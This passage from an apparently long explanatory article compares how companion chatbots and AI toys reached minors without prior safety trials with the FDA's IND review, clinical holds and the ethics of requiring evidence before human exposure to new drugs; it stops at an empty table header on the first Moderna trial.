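Since 2025, companies and lawmakers have also restricted minors' access to some AI products, chiefly companion chatbots, which hold open-ended conversations and often play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Unlike in medicine, companies released these products to teenagers and adults at about the same time, and the restrictions came afterwards. Common Sense Media (2025), an American charity that advises parents, surveyed 1,060 teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once.

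Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Families had sued the company over harm to their children, including suicides. The company cited regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked. It did not name a study or a result that would let minors return, so the exclusion lasts as long as the company chooses. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version with parental controls. It did not commit to testing the new version in a trial with teenagers before restoring their access.

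California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, in effect since January 2026, doesn't exclude minors. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit material. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will provide some evidence about harm, but only after people have been exposed, and a count of referrals can't show whether the chatbot helped or harmed anyone.

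A stricter Californian bill, AB 1064, came closer to making children's access depend on safety evidence. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. A company could in principle have lifted the ban on its chatbot by making it safer. But the bill did not specify which tests would show that a chatbot was safe enough, and no regulator would have assessed the chatbot before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying it might amount to a total ban for minors.

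China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required providers to get a guardian's consent before offering a minor emotional companionship, and to run a special mode for minors. A child's access would therefore depend on a guardian's permission, whatever the evidence showed. Providers also had to assess the security of their services when they launched human-like features or reached a certain size, and submit the report to the authorities, but the draft did not require trials with children.

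AI toys reach the youngest users. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* that a talking teddy bear called Kumma had told testers where to find matches and had discussed sex in detail. The manufacturer withdrew the bear, reviewed it and put it back on sale within weeks, based on its own judgment of the evidence. In January 2026 Steve Padilla, a Californian state senator, introduced SB 867, which would have stopped sales of toys with companion chatbots for four years to give regulators time to write safety rules. As introduced, the moratorium had a fixed end date, so it would not have ended early if a good study found the toys harmless after a year, or been extended if nobody had studied them.

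Most trials of conversational AI with minors have tested it for teaching. *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Xu et al., 2022) reports a trial with 117 children aged three to six. A program that asked questions during a story improved their understanding about as much as a human reader did. The program used a prepared script, so the result provides little evidence about toys that generate their own replies.

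*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems, but once it was removed, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the lower scores.

The better evidence on companionship comes from adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), 981 adults used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, though lonely people may just have used it more. In medicine, a carefully limited trial in adolescents would follow adult results like these. None of the companies or laws described here requires such a trial before minors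 get access or regain it.

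## How the drug rules are enforced

The rules on animal studies, starting doses and who may take part are mostly guidance. In the United States they have force because the FDA can stop a trial if its reviewers find the evidence in the IND inadequate.

### Thirty days of review

After the sponsor (the company or researcher responsible for the trial) files an IND, FDA specialists in manufacturing, toxicology, pharmacology, statistics and medicine have 30 days to review it. *CDER's Clinical Consideration for First-in-Human Trials* (Tydings, 2024) lists the possible outcomes: the trial may proceed, the FDA holds all or part of it, or the sponsor withdraws.

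If the FDA does nothing, the IND takes effect after 30 days. Congress ended this kind of default permission for the sale of drugs in 1962, but human testing can still begin this way. Under FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), the drug centre's staff must review every new IND within the 30 days, so silence should mean that they found no reason to object. However, Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026) reports that investors question the lack of a letter from the FDA and that some trial sites refuse to start without one. The foundation is a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA, and the report covers a meeting that a biotechnology trade association paid for.

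A sponsor may ignore reviewers' comments unless a hold order comes with them. Otherwise they are "solely advisory", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). The regulation, 21 CFR 312.42, allows the FDA to hold a phase 1 trial if:

- it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury
- the investigators are not qualified to run it
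- the investigator's brochure, which tells the trial's doctors about the drug, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete
- the IND doesn't contain enough information to assess the risks
- it is a trial for a life-threatening disease that improperly excludes men or women who could have children.

The FDA can hold a trial because information is missing, so it doesn't have to show that a drug is dangerous. It can hold phase 2 and 3 trials on the same grounds as phase 1 trials, and also if their design is clearly too poor to meet their aims. That last ground doesn't apply in phase 1, where the review is mainly about safety. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples of reasons for a hold, such as animals having received too little of the drug, or for too short a time, to support the planned human dose. Another example is a plan to dose all the volunteers at once with a product that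 could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction, as TeGenero did with TGN1412.

The FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before it orders a hold, unless patients are in immediate danger. The head of the review division makes the decision and can't delegate it. The order may come by telephone, with a written explanation within 30 days. During a hold, a trial that has not begun can't give anyone the drug. A running trial can't enrol anyone new, and patients already in it must stop taking the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

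To get the hold lifted, the sponsor must address every problem in the FDA's letter. The agency has 14 days to tell the sponsor if the reply is incomplete. If the reply is complete, the FDA has another 30 days to respond, a deadline it added to the Code of Federal Regulations in 1998 to carry out a 1997 law. Unlike in the first 30-day period, the trial stays on hold until the FDA says it may proceed, even if the deadline passes. If every trial under an IND has been on hold for a year, the agency may class the application as inactive.

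### Authorisation in the European Union

In the European Union, a sponsor needs authorisation from every country where the trial will run. Regulation 536/2014, which has applied since January 2022, lets the sponsor file one application for all of them through a shared portal. One country leads the assessment of the science, including animal studies, manufacturing and the protocol. Each country separately reviews matters such as consent forms, compensation for injury and whether the trial sites are suitable. Ethics committees work to the same deadlines, and a country must refuse the trial if its committee gives a negative opinion that is valid for the whole country.

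If the authorities ask no questions, the review takes up to 60 days: 10 to check that the application is complete, 45 to assess it and 5 to decide. Questions can extend the review to 106 days, and the authorities can take another 50 for gene and cell therapies and some other biotechnology products.

Authorisation is normally explicit, but if a country misses the deadline for its decision, the conclusion of the scientific assessment counts as the decision. A sponsor can therefore get tacit authorisation only after a regulator has written an assessment that supports the trial, whereas an American sponsor can start without any written judgment.

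### How often the FDA orders a hold

The best figures on holds are more than a decade old. The FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?* describes a study of the 1,410 first-time INDs that the agency's drug centre received in fiscal 2013. The FDA placed 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within 30 days. Companies and academic researchers had similar rates.

Problems with the planned trial contributed to 67 of the holds, product quality to 60 and animal toxicology to 39, with some overlap. Product quality led only among holds with a single reason, by 35 to 34, though Bioprocess Online (2023) reported that manufacturing was the most cited reason. Most of the problems were gaps in the application. In 62 of the 67 cases involving the planned trial, nobody had yet seen harm in people, but the protocol lacked safeguards such as rules for when to stop dosing. Seven applications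 left out most or all of the information on how the drug was made. In about a third of the toxicology cases, or roughly one in every hundred INDs filed that year, the animals had suffered harm that ruled out human dosing.

Within a year the FDA had released 64 of the 125 held INDs, after a median of 111 days, so about 96% of the year's INDs had received permission by then.

This low rate may understate the review's effect, because sponsors know what reviewers expect and usually spend 12 to 18 months on the necessary studies before they file. They abandon many dangerous drugs at that stage. Some sponsors withdraw an IND when they learn that a hold is coming, and the FDA has found that discussion resolves most potential holds. The rate also doesn't measure how many dangerous trials the reviewers let through. It includes trials that weren't first-in-human, since 48 of the held INDs were for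 new uses or forms of approved drugs.

Hold rates differ by type of drug. According to Awesome Capital's *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* (2024), an FDA analysis of 956 cancer products with INDs from 2014 to 2017 found that 75, or about 8%, had been on hold. Two thirds of those holds came before phase 1 began, usually over safety, the starting dose, the plan for raising it or the choice of patients. First-in-human trials and inexperienced sponsors accounted for most of the holds. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* found that about a quarter of INDs for plant-based drugs up to 2020 ended their first review on hold or withdrawn.

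Newer figures are mostly counts of holds, and they differ. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) gave 380 holds at the drug centre in fiscal 2022, up from 198 in 2012, and 115 at the centre for biological products in calendar 2022. The Wall Street Journal counted 747 across the agency by mid-December 2022, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023). The counts probably measure different things. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) counted 360 letters for full holds alone in fiscal 2017, while Pink Sheet's 2023 article gave only 234 holds of all kinds for 2018.

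The Journal also found that holds rose by 66% between 2014 and 2021 while applications rose by 43%, which suggests a moderate increase in the rate of holds per application. But holds on gene and cell therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022. An official quoted in RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024) partly credited earlier meetings with sponsors for fewer holds on biological products.

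Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because neither the FDA nor the sponsor has to announce a hold. Publicly traded companies usually tell their investors, but those announcements are a skewed sample. Of 39 holds on cancer trials that became public between 2016 and 2021, 29 concerned toxicity, far more than the complete data for 2013 would suggest. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy commissioner of the FDA, and his colleagues proposed in 2017 that the agency publish its reasons within ten days of ordering or lifting a hold. Other companies testing similar drugs could then learn of a danger before exposing their own volunteers to it.

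### The sanctions behind a hold

An institutional review board (ethics committee) must also approve a trial before it starts. The board examines the consent form and weighs the risks to volunteers, and it can later suspend the trial. Sponsors may pay a commercial board for the review, which gives the board a financial reason to approve. In 2009, congressional investigators sent three boards a plan to test a fictitious surgical gel. Two rejected it, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it.

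FDA inspectors can visit trial sites and compare the sponsor's reports with patients' records. If an investigator repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules or submits false information, the agency can disqualify that person from receiving experimental drugs. The investigator is entitled to a hearing first, which takes time, so FDA guidance allows the agency to place a hold on any trial the investigator is involved in when misconduct puts volunteers at continuing risk.

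The FDA can also refuse to rely on a trial's data. For a company that hopes to sell a drug, this may be a greater threat than a fine, because the company can't get approval without acceptable evidence. The threat has little effect on somebody who doesn't intend to apply for approval.

Shipping an unapproved drug across state lines for human use without a valid IND is also a crime under the 1938 Act. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, even without proof of intent. If the offender meant to defraud or mislead, the maximum is three years.

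### Three cases of exposure without permission

Synthes, a Pennsylvania maker of orthopaedic devices, owned Norian, which made a bone cement. The FDA had cleared the cement for filling certain gaps in bone, but its label warned against using it for compression fractures of the spine. Testing it there required an investigational device exemption, the device equivalent of an IND. From 2002 to 2004 the companies tested the cement in the spine without one. They trained selected surgeons to use it there and collected the results, and they presented this work as a test of the market.

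Laboratory tests had already shown that the cement could make human blood clot, and in a pig it had caused clots in the lungs. Three elderly patients died on the operating table. After the third death, the companies left the cement on sale because a recall would have meant telling the FDA about the deaths. They then misled FDA inspectors. In 2010 both companies pleaded guilty and were fined about $23 million in total. Four executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and received prison terms of five to nine months. Prosecutors had to prove only that the executives were in a position to prevent the violations, not that they had intended to break the law or that the cement had killed anyone.

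William Halford, an immunologist at Southern Illinois University, avoided American review by leaving the country. He believed he could treat herpes with a vaccine made from a live, weakened herpes virus. In 2016 he and his company, Rational Vaccines, flew about 20 people, mostly Americans, to the Caribbean island of St Kitts for injections. He had neither an IND nor ethics committee approval, and the St Kitts government later said nobody had told it about the trial. In 2013 he had also injected patients in hotel rooms near his university in Illinois.

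Halford died of cancer in June 2017, two months before Kaiser Health News exposed the trial. By then investors, including the billionaire Peter Thiel, had put millions of dollars into the company. Some participants reported lasting side effects and sued. American officials opened a criminal investigation, but Halford, the man most responsible, could no longer be prosecuted. The trial was also too small and too loosely controlled to show whether the vaccine worked.

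He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, and a third child followed in 2019. The fathers had HIV, but doctors could already safely prevent them from passing it on, so the children had no medical need for the edits. He had used a forged ethics approval. China's 2003 guidelines forbade starting a pregnancy with such embryos but set no penalty, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime.

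A drug trial can stop after a bad result, and the volunteers stop taking the drug. But the girls will have their edits for life and may pass them to their own children, so punishment afterwards couldn't limit the exposure. American law blocks such experiments more firmly than other trials. Since December 2015, Congress has used annual spending laws to bar the FDA from accepting an IND that involves an edited embryo. The law treats any such filing as never received, so the 30-day clock can't start and the trial can't go ahead just because the FDA hasn't objected.

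### Clinics and sponsors' data

Thousands of people receive untested treatments without joining a trial. By 2021, about 1,500 American businesses were selling unapproved stem cell treatments for conditions from arthritis to Parkinson's disease. Many argued that their treatments were surgery, not drugs, because they only moved a patient's own cells from one part of the body to another. In 2015, three women lost much of their sight after a Florida clinic injected cells from their own fat into both eyes. They had paid $5,000 each, and at least one believed she was in a trial, because the clinic had listed one on the government's public register.

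The FDA sued that clinic's operator and won in 2019. It lost a similar case in California in 2022, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2024. The courts now largely accept that these products are drugs, but the agency must still pursue clinics one at a time. A state can make this harder. Since July 2025, Florida has let doctors offer some stem cell treatments that the FDA has not approved, if they tell patients so.

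Sponsors who file an IND supply nearly all the evidence in it themselves, and reviewers rarely see the animals. In 1976 an FDA pathologist examined a rat study from Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the largest American testing companies, and found results that could not be real. Investigators discovered that the company had invented data in many studies of drugs and pesticides, and a court convicted three of its former managers in 1983. The FDA responded with rules on good laboratory practice (GLP), which require laboratories to keep original records, have a separate unit check the work and admit inspectors. Sponsors must now also submit data on individual animals from many studies in a standard electronic format, so that reviewers can analyze the data themselves.

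These measures make fraud harder, but they can't ensure that a company has asked the right question. TeGenero's monkey results were genuine.

### Moving trials abroad

Unlike Halford, a company can also legally run its first trial in a country with a lighter review. The FDA accepts data from a foreign trial without an IND if the trial followed good clinical practice, including ethical review, and if the agency can inspect the records. American patients may therefore enter phase 2 based on a phase 1 trial that no FDA reviewer saw in advance.

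| Route | Who judges the safety evidence | Time limit for the regulator | If the regulator doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, IND | FDA and an ethics board | 30 days | The trial may start, if the board has approved it |
| European Union | National regulators and ethics committees | 60 days, or 106 with questions | The scientific conclusion becomes the decision |
| Australia, notification | An ethics committee | None | The trial may start; the regulator does not assess the data |
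| China, drug regulator | The regulator and an ethics committee | 60 working days, or 30 for some new drugs | The trial may start |
| China, investigator-initiated trial | The hospital's ethics committee | None; the hospital files a notice | The drug regulator is not involved |

Australia requires an ethics committee with scientific expertise to judge the safety evidence, but the regulator must normally review the highest-risk cell and gene therapies itself. In China, a hospital can test a product in patients after local ethics approval and a simple filing, and the company can later use the results in an application to the drug regulator.

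Lighter review probably attracts trials. The number of phase 1 cancer trials starting in Australia each year rose from 18 in 2012 to 75 in 2022, and most of the sponsors were small North American companies. But Australia also refunds small companies up to 43.5% of what they spend on research, so its popularity doesn't show how much the lighter review matters.

### Changes to speed up American trials

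FDA leaders have begun to treat this competition as a reason for reform. Venable's *The Latest Leadership Changes and Discussions on Increasing Drug Development* describes a Boston meeting where Vinay Prasad, then head of the centre for biological products, said the United States trailed Australia in starting phase 1 trials. In January 2026 his centre announced a more flexible approach to manufacturing requirements for cell and gene therapies. In April the agency began two trial projects in which sponsors report results to it as they come in. It has also proposed an optional notification pathway, similar to Australia's, for some phase 1 trials of drugs that are already well enough understood. These measures came alongside the pilot for filing INDs in parts and the move away from animal tests.

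The case for urgency rests largely on China. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, Chinese companies started 32% of the world's industry trials in 2025, up from 1% in 2009, while American companies started 35%. But Chinese companies ran 88% of their trials only in China, so most of this growth is new Chinese research rather than trials that left the United States. The number of Phase 1 trials started worldwide fell by 14% in 2025, mainly among sponsors based outside the United States.

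The 30-day review is also a small part of the delay. The studies before it take 12 to 18 months. The National Cancer Institute (2026) reports that at American cancer centres in 2023, the median time from submitting a protocol to opening a trial ranged from 80 to 180 days, depending on the sponsor. Contracts, budgets and local approvals take up much of that time. In its report, the foundation suggested a 14-day review for low-risk INDs, which would save about two weeks.

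Some of its other suggestions would save more time without affecting safety evidence. The ethics board could work in parallel with the FDA, and a national network of sites could be ready to start trials quickly. Clearer guidance might also prevent some unnecessary studies, since companies often fear a hold and submit more than the rules require. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, complained to Pink Sheet that reviewers raise questions around day 29 and end up asking for something close to an application to sell the drug.

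Other suggestions would weaken the gate. One would let volunteers receive low doses on the basis of animal studies done outside the GLP rules, while the company completed the formal studies. Another would let the company send the detailed animal data after the trial had started. Under the report's suggestions, early dosing would require safeguards, such as a familiar type of drug and a deadline for the remaining work. Even so, people would take the drug before anyone had finished the checks that the FDA introduced after the Industrial Bio-Test fraud.

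The agency would also have fewer people to catch mistakes, since its workforce has shrunk by about 20%. If a lighter review made early trials slightly more dangerous, it might take years to notice, because serious injuries in phase 1 are so rare that even a doubling of the rate would be hard to distinguish from chance.

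## The ethical arguments for waiting and against it

Some proposals for speeding up American trials would let volunteers take a drug before the company has finished the formal animal studies. Whether that wrongs the volunteers depends on why the studies have to come first. Research ethicists give several reasons, some much stronger than others, and critics of drug regulation respond that waiting also causes deaths.

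### What the research codes require

In August 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted sixteen German doctors and officials, most of them for their part in experiments on prisoners. The judgment set out ten conditions for research on people, now known as *The Nuremberg Code*. The third requires investigators to base an experiment on animal results and knowledge of the disease, so that the expected results justify doing it. Under this principle, the earlier work must show that a drug is probably safe and also give some reason to think the experiment is worth the risk to a person.

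Other principles limit the risk. The risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and nobody should run an experiment that they have reason to believe will kill or disable someone. The judges allowed one possible exception to the second rule, for experiments in which the doctors are also subjects.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, adopted in 1964 and last revised in October 2024, calls for adequate laboratory work but for animal experiments only "as appropriate", which leaves room for newer non-animal methods. It also states that the search for knowledge may never take precedence over the rights and interests of the people in the study. Since 2024, it has stated that its principles also hold in public health emergencies.

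American drug law enforces only part of the Nuremberg principle. The FDA checks whether a first trial is reasonably safe, but it largely leaves the company to judge whether the drug is promising enough to test.

### Why the evidence should come first

Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University who has written widely on first-in-human trials, starts from a presumption against new treatments. *Ethics of Early Clinical Trials of Bio-Artificial Organs* summarises a lecture in which he called all drugs, vaccines and devices "born guilty", meaning that they are poisons until somebody learns how to use them safely. This presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to start human trials, but it doesn't establish how much proof they need before the first dose.

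One argument for waiting is that volunteers bear risk for other people's benefit. A healthy person in a phase 1 trial gets paid but gains nothing medically, and most patients in such trials gain little. *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials* (Kimmelman and London, 2011) argued that the case for a very early trial should therefore rest on the value of the knowledge and on the removal of avoidable risks, and that investigators should tell volunteers they are unlikely to benefit. A risk is avoidable if a two-week animal study would have revealed it.

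Many people are paid to take risks for others, however, and fishing and roofing are much more dangerous than most phase 1 trials. But employers also have to remove the dangers they reasonably can. *Consider drug efficacy before first-in-human trials* (Kimmelman and Federico, 2017) cited a European Medicines Agency count of severe accidents in only 2 of 3,100 first-in-human trials since 2005. But all of those trials followed animal studies, so the count can't show how safe first trials would be without them.

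Another reason to wait is that consent requires information. The Nuremberg judges wanted each subject to know the hazards "reasonably to be expected". Before anyone has tested a drug, nobody can list them. Kimmelman (2012), in *A theoretical framework for early human studies*, described researchers as starting with almost no knowledge of what might happen, how likely it is, or which doses and conditions would produce a good result.

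People can consent to an unknown risk, and M3(R2) already relies on this when it allows women to join early trials despite unidentified risks to a pregnancy. Such consent seems valid when the ignorance is unavoidable, but it is much weaker when the company could have identified the risk in a few weeks and chose not to.

Weak early evidence also leads to wasted trials later. More than half of the drugs that fail in phases 2 and 3 fail because they don't work, and every failed trial uses patients, money and investigators that could have gone to a better drug. Kimmelman and Federico blamed these failures partly on poor animal work that nobody outside the company examines. Before the fatal trial in Rennes, Bial's 63-page brochure for investigators had fewer than two pages on evidence that BIA 10-2474 had the intended effect. At least five other drugs designed to act in a similar way had already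 failed in people. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, told a 2016 workshop that he couldn't recall the agency ever refusing a phase 1 study because it doubted the drug would work.

The animal studies are often badly done. Kimmelman and London cited a review in which only 12% of the studies assigned animals to treatment at random, and only 14% had someone assess the results without knowing which animals had received the drug. In stroke research, journals' preference for positive results had inflated the apparent effect of treatments by about 30%. Kimmelman and London proposed that reviewers also look at how similar drugs have fared. Their example was semagacestat, an Alzheimer's drug that left patients worse off than a placebo did. Eight other drugs aimed at the same protein, amyloid, had already failed or proved too toxic.

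This approach risks blocking drugs that work. A panel that counted earlier failures might have stopped lecanemab and donanemab, two anti-amyloid antibodies that modestly slow Alzheimer's disease and that the FDA fully approved in 2023 and 2024, respectively. Kimmelman and London had acknowledged that some version of the anti-amyloid idea might eventually succeed, and Kimmelman and Federico wanted reviewers to examine the evidence critically without always requiring it to be strong. For a fairly harmless drug against a disease with no good animal model, they would accept a limited suggestion of benefit. Phelan (2026), in *It Is Time To Require Human-Relevant Efficacy Evidence Before First-In-Human Trials*, went further and argued that advanced laboratory models of human disease can now supply evidence of efficacy. Phelan is a consultant, and regulators have not settled how far to trust those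 models, even on safety.

The argument about waste also applies in emergencies. In April 2020, London and Kimmelman warned against treating the pandemic as an exception to normal research standards. *COVID-19 Treatments* (Simmons, 2020) reports that they wanted doctors to join large coordinated trials and avoid small studies without control groups. The case of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, soon supported their warning. The FDA authorised its emergency use against COVID-19 in March 2020 on limited evidence and withdrew the authorisation in June, after the large British RECOVERY trial had found no benefit. The same trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives.

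Finally, some harms can't be undone. *Designing Preclinical Studies in Germline Gene Editing* quotes Kimmelman's view that a trial should never exceed "a modest translational distance" from the experiments before it. This distance is the gap between what scientists have tested and what they propose to do to a person. A larger gap makes the outcome harder to foresee, which matters most when the exposure is permanent, as it was for the children He Jiankui edited as embryos.

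A death from untreated disease is as permanent as one caused by the technology. Still, investigators who wait can run the trial later, but they can't undo an exposure. This difference matters little to a patient who will die before the trial starts, but a great deal when the exposure can persist or spread and nobody urgently needs the treatment.

### The cost of delay

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against the American system in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He found that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 amendments. He found little sign that the amendments had reduced the share of useless drugs, which would have been a gain. He estimated that the amendments cost patients as much as a tax of 5% to 10% on their medicines.

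In the same year William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain and found that many useful drugs reached British patients first. People came to call this the drug lag. Wardell later estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. By then its maker had withdrawn the tablets in Britain because they damaged patients' eyes, blinding some of them. Wardell was wrong about practolol, but other drugs of the same type did turn out to prevent deaths after heart attacks. The delay therefore led to some American deaths that these drugs would have prevented, while protecting other Americans from losing their sight to practolol.

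In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), Dale Gieringer estimated that FDA delay led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade and that caution saved no more than about 10,000 lives in the same period. The first range is wide because it depended heavily on his assumptions. A later study had a better natural experiment, because a 1992 law let the FDA collect fees from companies and hire more reviewers. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life.

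The FDA's lag behind Europe has since largely disappeared. A 2017 post on the opinion blog Respectful Insolence, *What if rather than being too stringent about drug approval the FDA*, called the slow FDA a myth. Better evidence for the comparison with Europe comes from Downing and colleagues (2012). *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* found a median review time of 322 days at the FDA and 366 at its European counterpart.

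This literature mostly measures the effects of requiring evidence before sale, rather than before first human exposure. Peltzman's figures can't separate the effect of requiring proof of effectiveness from that of the new rules on human testing, because the two changes came almost together. The number of new drugs had also begun to fall before 1962. The argument still applies to first exposure, because a delay at the start can postpone everything after it. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and extra studies delay its first human trial by six months. If the drug succeeds, 500 people will have died who could have been saved. Since roughly nine in ten drugs fail after entering human trials, the expected loss, judged before the first trial, is closer to 50 lives.

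The fifty lives should count, but regulators have little incentive to count them, because an injured volunteer can be identified and can sue, while patients who die waiting for a drug rarely know it exists. The best answer to this objection is that much of the work needn't add delay. A company has to manufacture the drug and find a dose anyway, and the Sabin Vaccine Institute's *Q&A* notes that animal studies of vaccines don't usually hold up trials, because some can continue alongside them. The objection is strongest against a study that is the only thing holding up a trial and is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

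### Adults who want to take the risk

Jessica Flanigan, a philosopher at the University of Richmond, objects to the gate even where it saves lives. In *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), she argues from informed consent. A competent adult may refuse a treatment that would save her life, because it is her body and she knows best how much she values health against other things. Flanigan argues that the same reasons give her a right to take a drug that a regulator thinks too dangerous. Regulators could still test and certify drugs, but they couldn't forbid people to use uncertified ones. She accepts limits where drug use harms others, as when careless use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria.

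Her argument is powerful for a dying patient who has read the evidence, but it fits a first-in-human trial less well. There, a company has recruited and paid a volunteer to serve its purposes, rather than the volunteer seeking out a drug for her own, and the company knows far more than she does. A rule about what the company must do before recruiting her restricts the company first. It resembles a rule requiring scaffolding on building sites, which few people regard as an insult to the builders' autonomy.

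Certification also depends on trials. If patients could buy any drug immediately, companies would have less reason to fund trials, and patients would have less reason to accept a 50% chance of a placebo. Flanigan can answer that people have no duty to serve as research subjects so that others can get information more easily. That is true, but the right to choose would be worth less if nobody knew what the drugs did.

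Campaigners for access have usually asked for less than Flanigan does. The Abigail Alliance, founded by the father of a young woman who died of cancer, sued the FDA to establish a constitutional right for terminally ill patients to buy experimental drugs, but only those that had completed phase 1. It lost in a federal appeals court in 2007.

### When the evidence is too weak to wait for

Another objection is that waiting has a sound purpose but the studies may not achieve it. Animal studies miss many human toxicities, and one that finds no toxicity predicts human safety only modestly better than a guess. In *How Can Institutional Review Boards Best Interpret Preclinical Data?*, a reply to Kimmelman and London, Lavery (2011) thought that inferring human risk from animal data takes "a leap of faith" however good the data are. If so, a company could spend a year on studies that leave the volunteers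 hardly better informed.

The reply is that animal studies are useful for more than prediction, since they also guide dosing and monitoring and stop some very toxic drugs. But this doesn't justify waiting for a study that can't detect the relevant danger. More monkey studies would have delayed the TGN1412 trial without protecting anyone, although a better test on human cells would have been worth waiting for.

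### A simple test for waiting

These arguments turn on quantities, so it helps to write them down. Let *p* be the chance that the technology has a serious hidden hazard, *s* the chance that the proposed study would find it, and *H* the number of people who would be injured before anyone could stop the exposure. Going ahead now leads to *p × H* expected injuries. If the company waits and acts on the result, only the hazards that the study misses still cause harm, which leaves *p × (1 − s) × H*. The difference is what waiting achieves, so waiting pays when:

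p × s × H > cost of delay

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a hidden hazard is 2% and the study would find it 70% of the time. The drug has a one in ten chance of reaching patients and, if it works, will prevent 60 injuries a year. If the study takes six months, the delay leads to an expected 60 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 3, injuries that the drug would have prevented.

A study can also wrongly find a harmless drug unsafe. Suppose a harmless drug has a 10% chance of this, and that abandoning or reworking it allows 20 injuries that it would have prevented. This adds 0.98 × 0.1 × 20, or about 2 injuries, for a total of about 5.

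| People injured if a hazard exists | Injuries averted by waiting | Against a delay cost of 3 | With false alarms, a cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.11 | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 100 | 1.4 | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 300 | 4.2 | Wait | Go ahead |
| 1,000 | 14 | Wait | Wait |

The same study can be a waste of time before a trial with eight volunteers but essential before a thousand people take the drug. M3(R2) broadly follows this logic in its order of studies, requiring more evidence as exposure grows.

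Sentinel dosing reduces *H* when harm appears quickly, so it can partly substitute for waiting. It does little when harm appears slowly, as it did with fialuridine, and the case for waiting remains in such cases.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends heavily on guesses. With a 2% chance of a hazard, and leaving out false alarms, waiting is worthwhile if the hazard would injure at least about 214 people. For a drug that acts in a completely new way, the chance might be 10%, and the threshold falls to about 43. Nobody can measure that chance before the first trial. *A few ethical issues in translational research for gene and cell therapy* recounts that the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics, found no mathematical formula for the risks of research but still asked reviewers not to be arbitrary. The test can show which guess a disagreement depends on, but not whether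 that guess is correct.

Expected counts also don't show who bears the harm. The three injuries from delay would happen to people who are already ill, while the injuries from the trial would be caused by a company and happen to healthy volunteers. The count is the same whether or not the people harmed understood the risk. It also doesn't show how likely or severe the possible outcomes are, so fourteen expected injuries may mean a small chance that a thousand people are hurt at once, perhaps for life.

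When millions of people might benefit, the harm from delay is so large that the test would approve almost anything done to a few volunteers, including experiments likely to kill them. The codes forbid such experiments. The test is therefore usable only with a limit on the risk to each person, and that limit can't rise indefinitely as the benefit to others grows.

### The first Moderna trial, March 2020

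Both the ceiling and the arithmetic applied during the pandemic. On 13 January 2020, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled the design of a vaccine, mRNA-1273. It uses messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, wrapped in tiny particles of fat. The RNA makes cells produce the coronavirus's spike protein, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. The Associated Press' *Trial of Moderna’s coronavirus vaccine starts Monday, government official says* (2020) reported that the first injection was planned for 16 March, 63 days after the design was settled.

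Scientific American's *Researchers Rush to Test Coronavirus Vaccine in People*, published five days before that injection, reported that the researchers would not wait to see whether the vaccine protected animals. Testing for protection first was customary but not legally required. For evidence of safety, the researchers relied mainly on similar vaccines. The table draws on *DMID Protocol 20-0003* (2021), a later version of the trial plan from NIAID, the NIH institute that ran the study, and on *2.6.1 Introduction* (2025), a released part of Moderna's filing to the FDA.

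| Evidence | State when the trial began |
|---|---|
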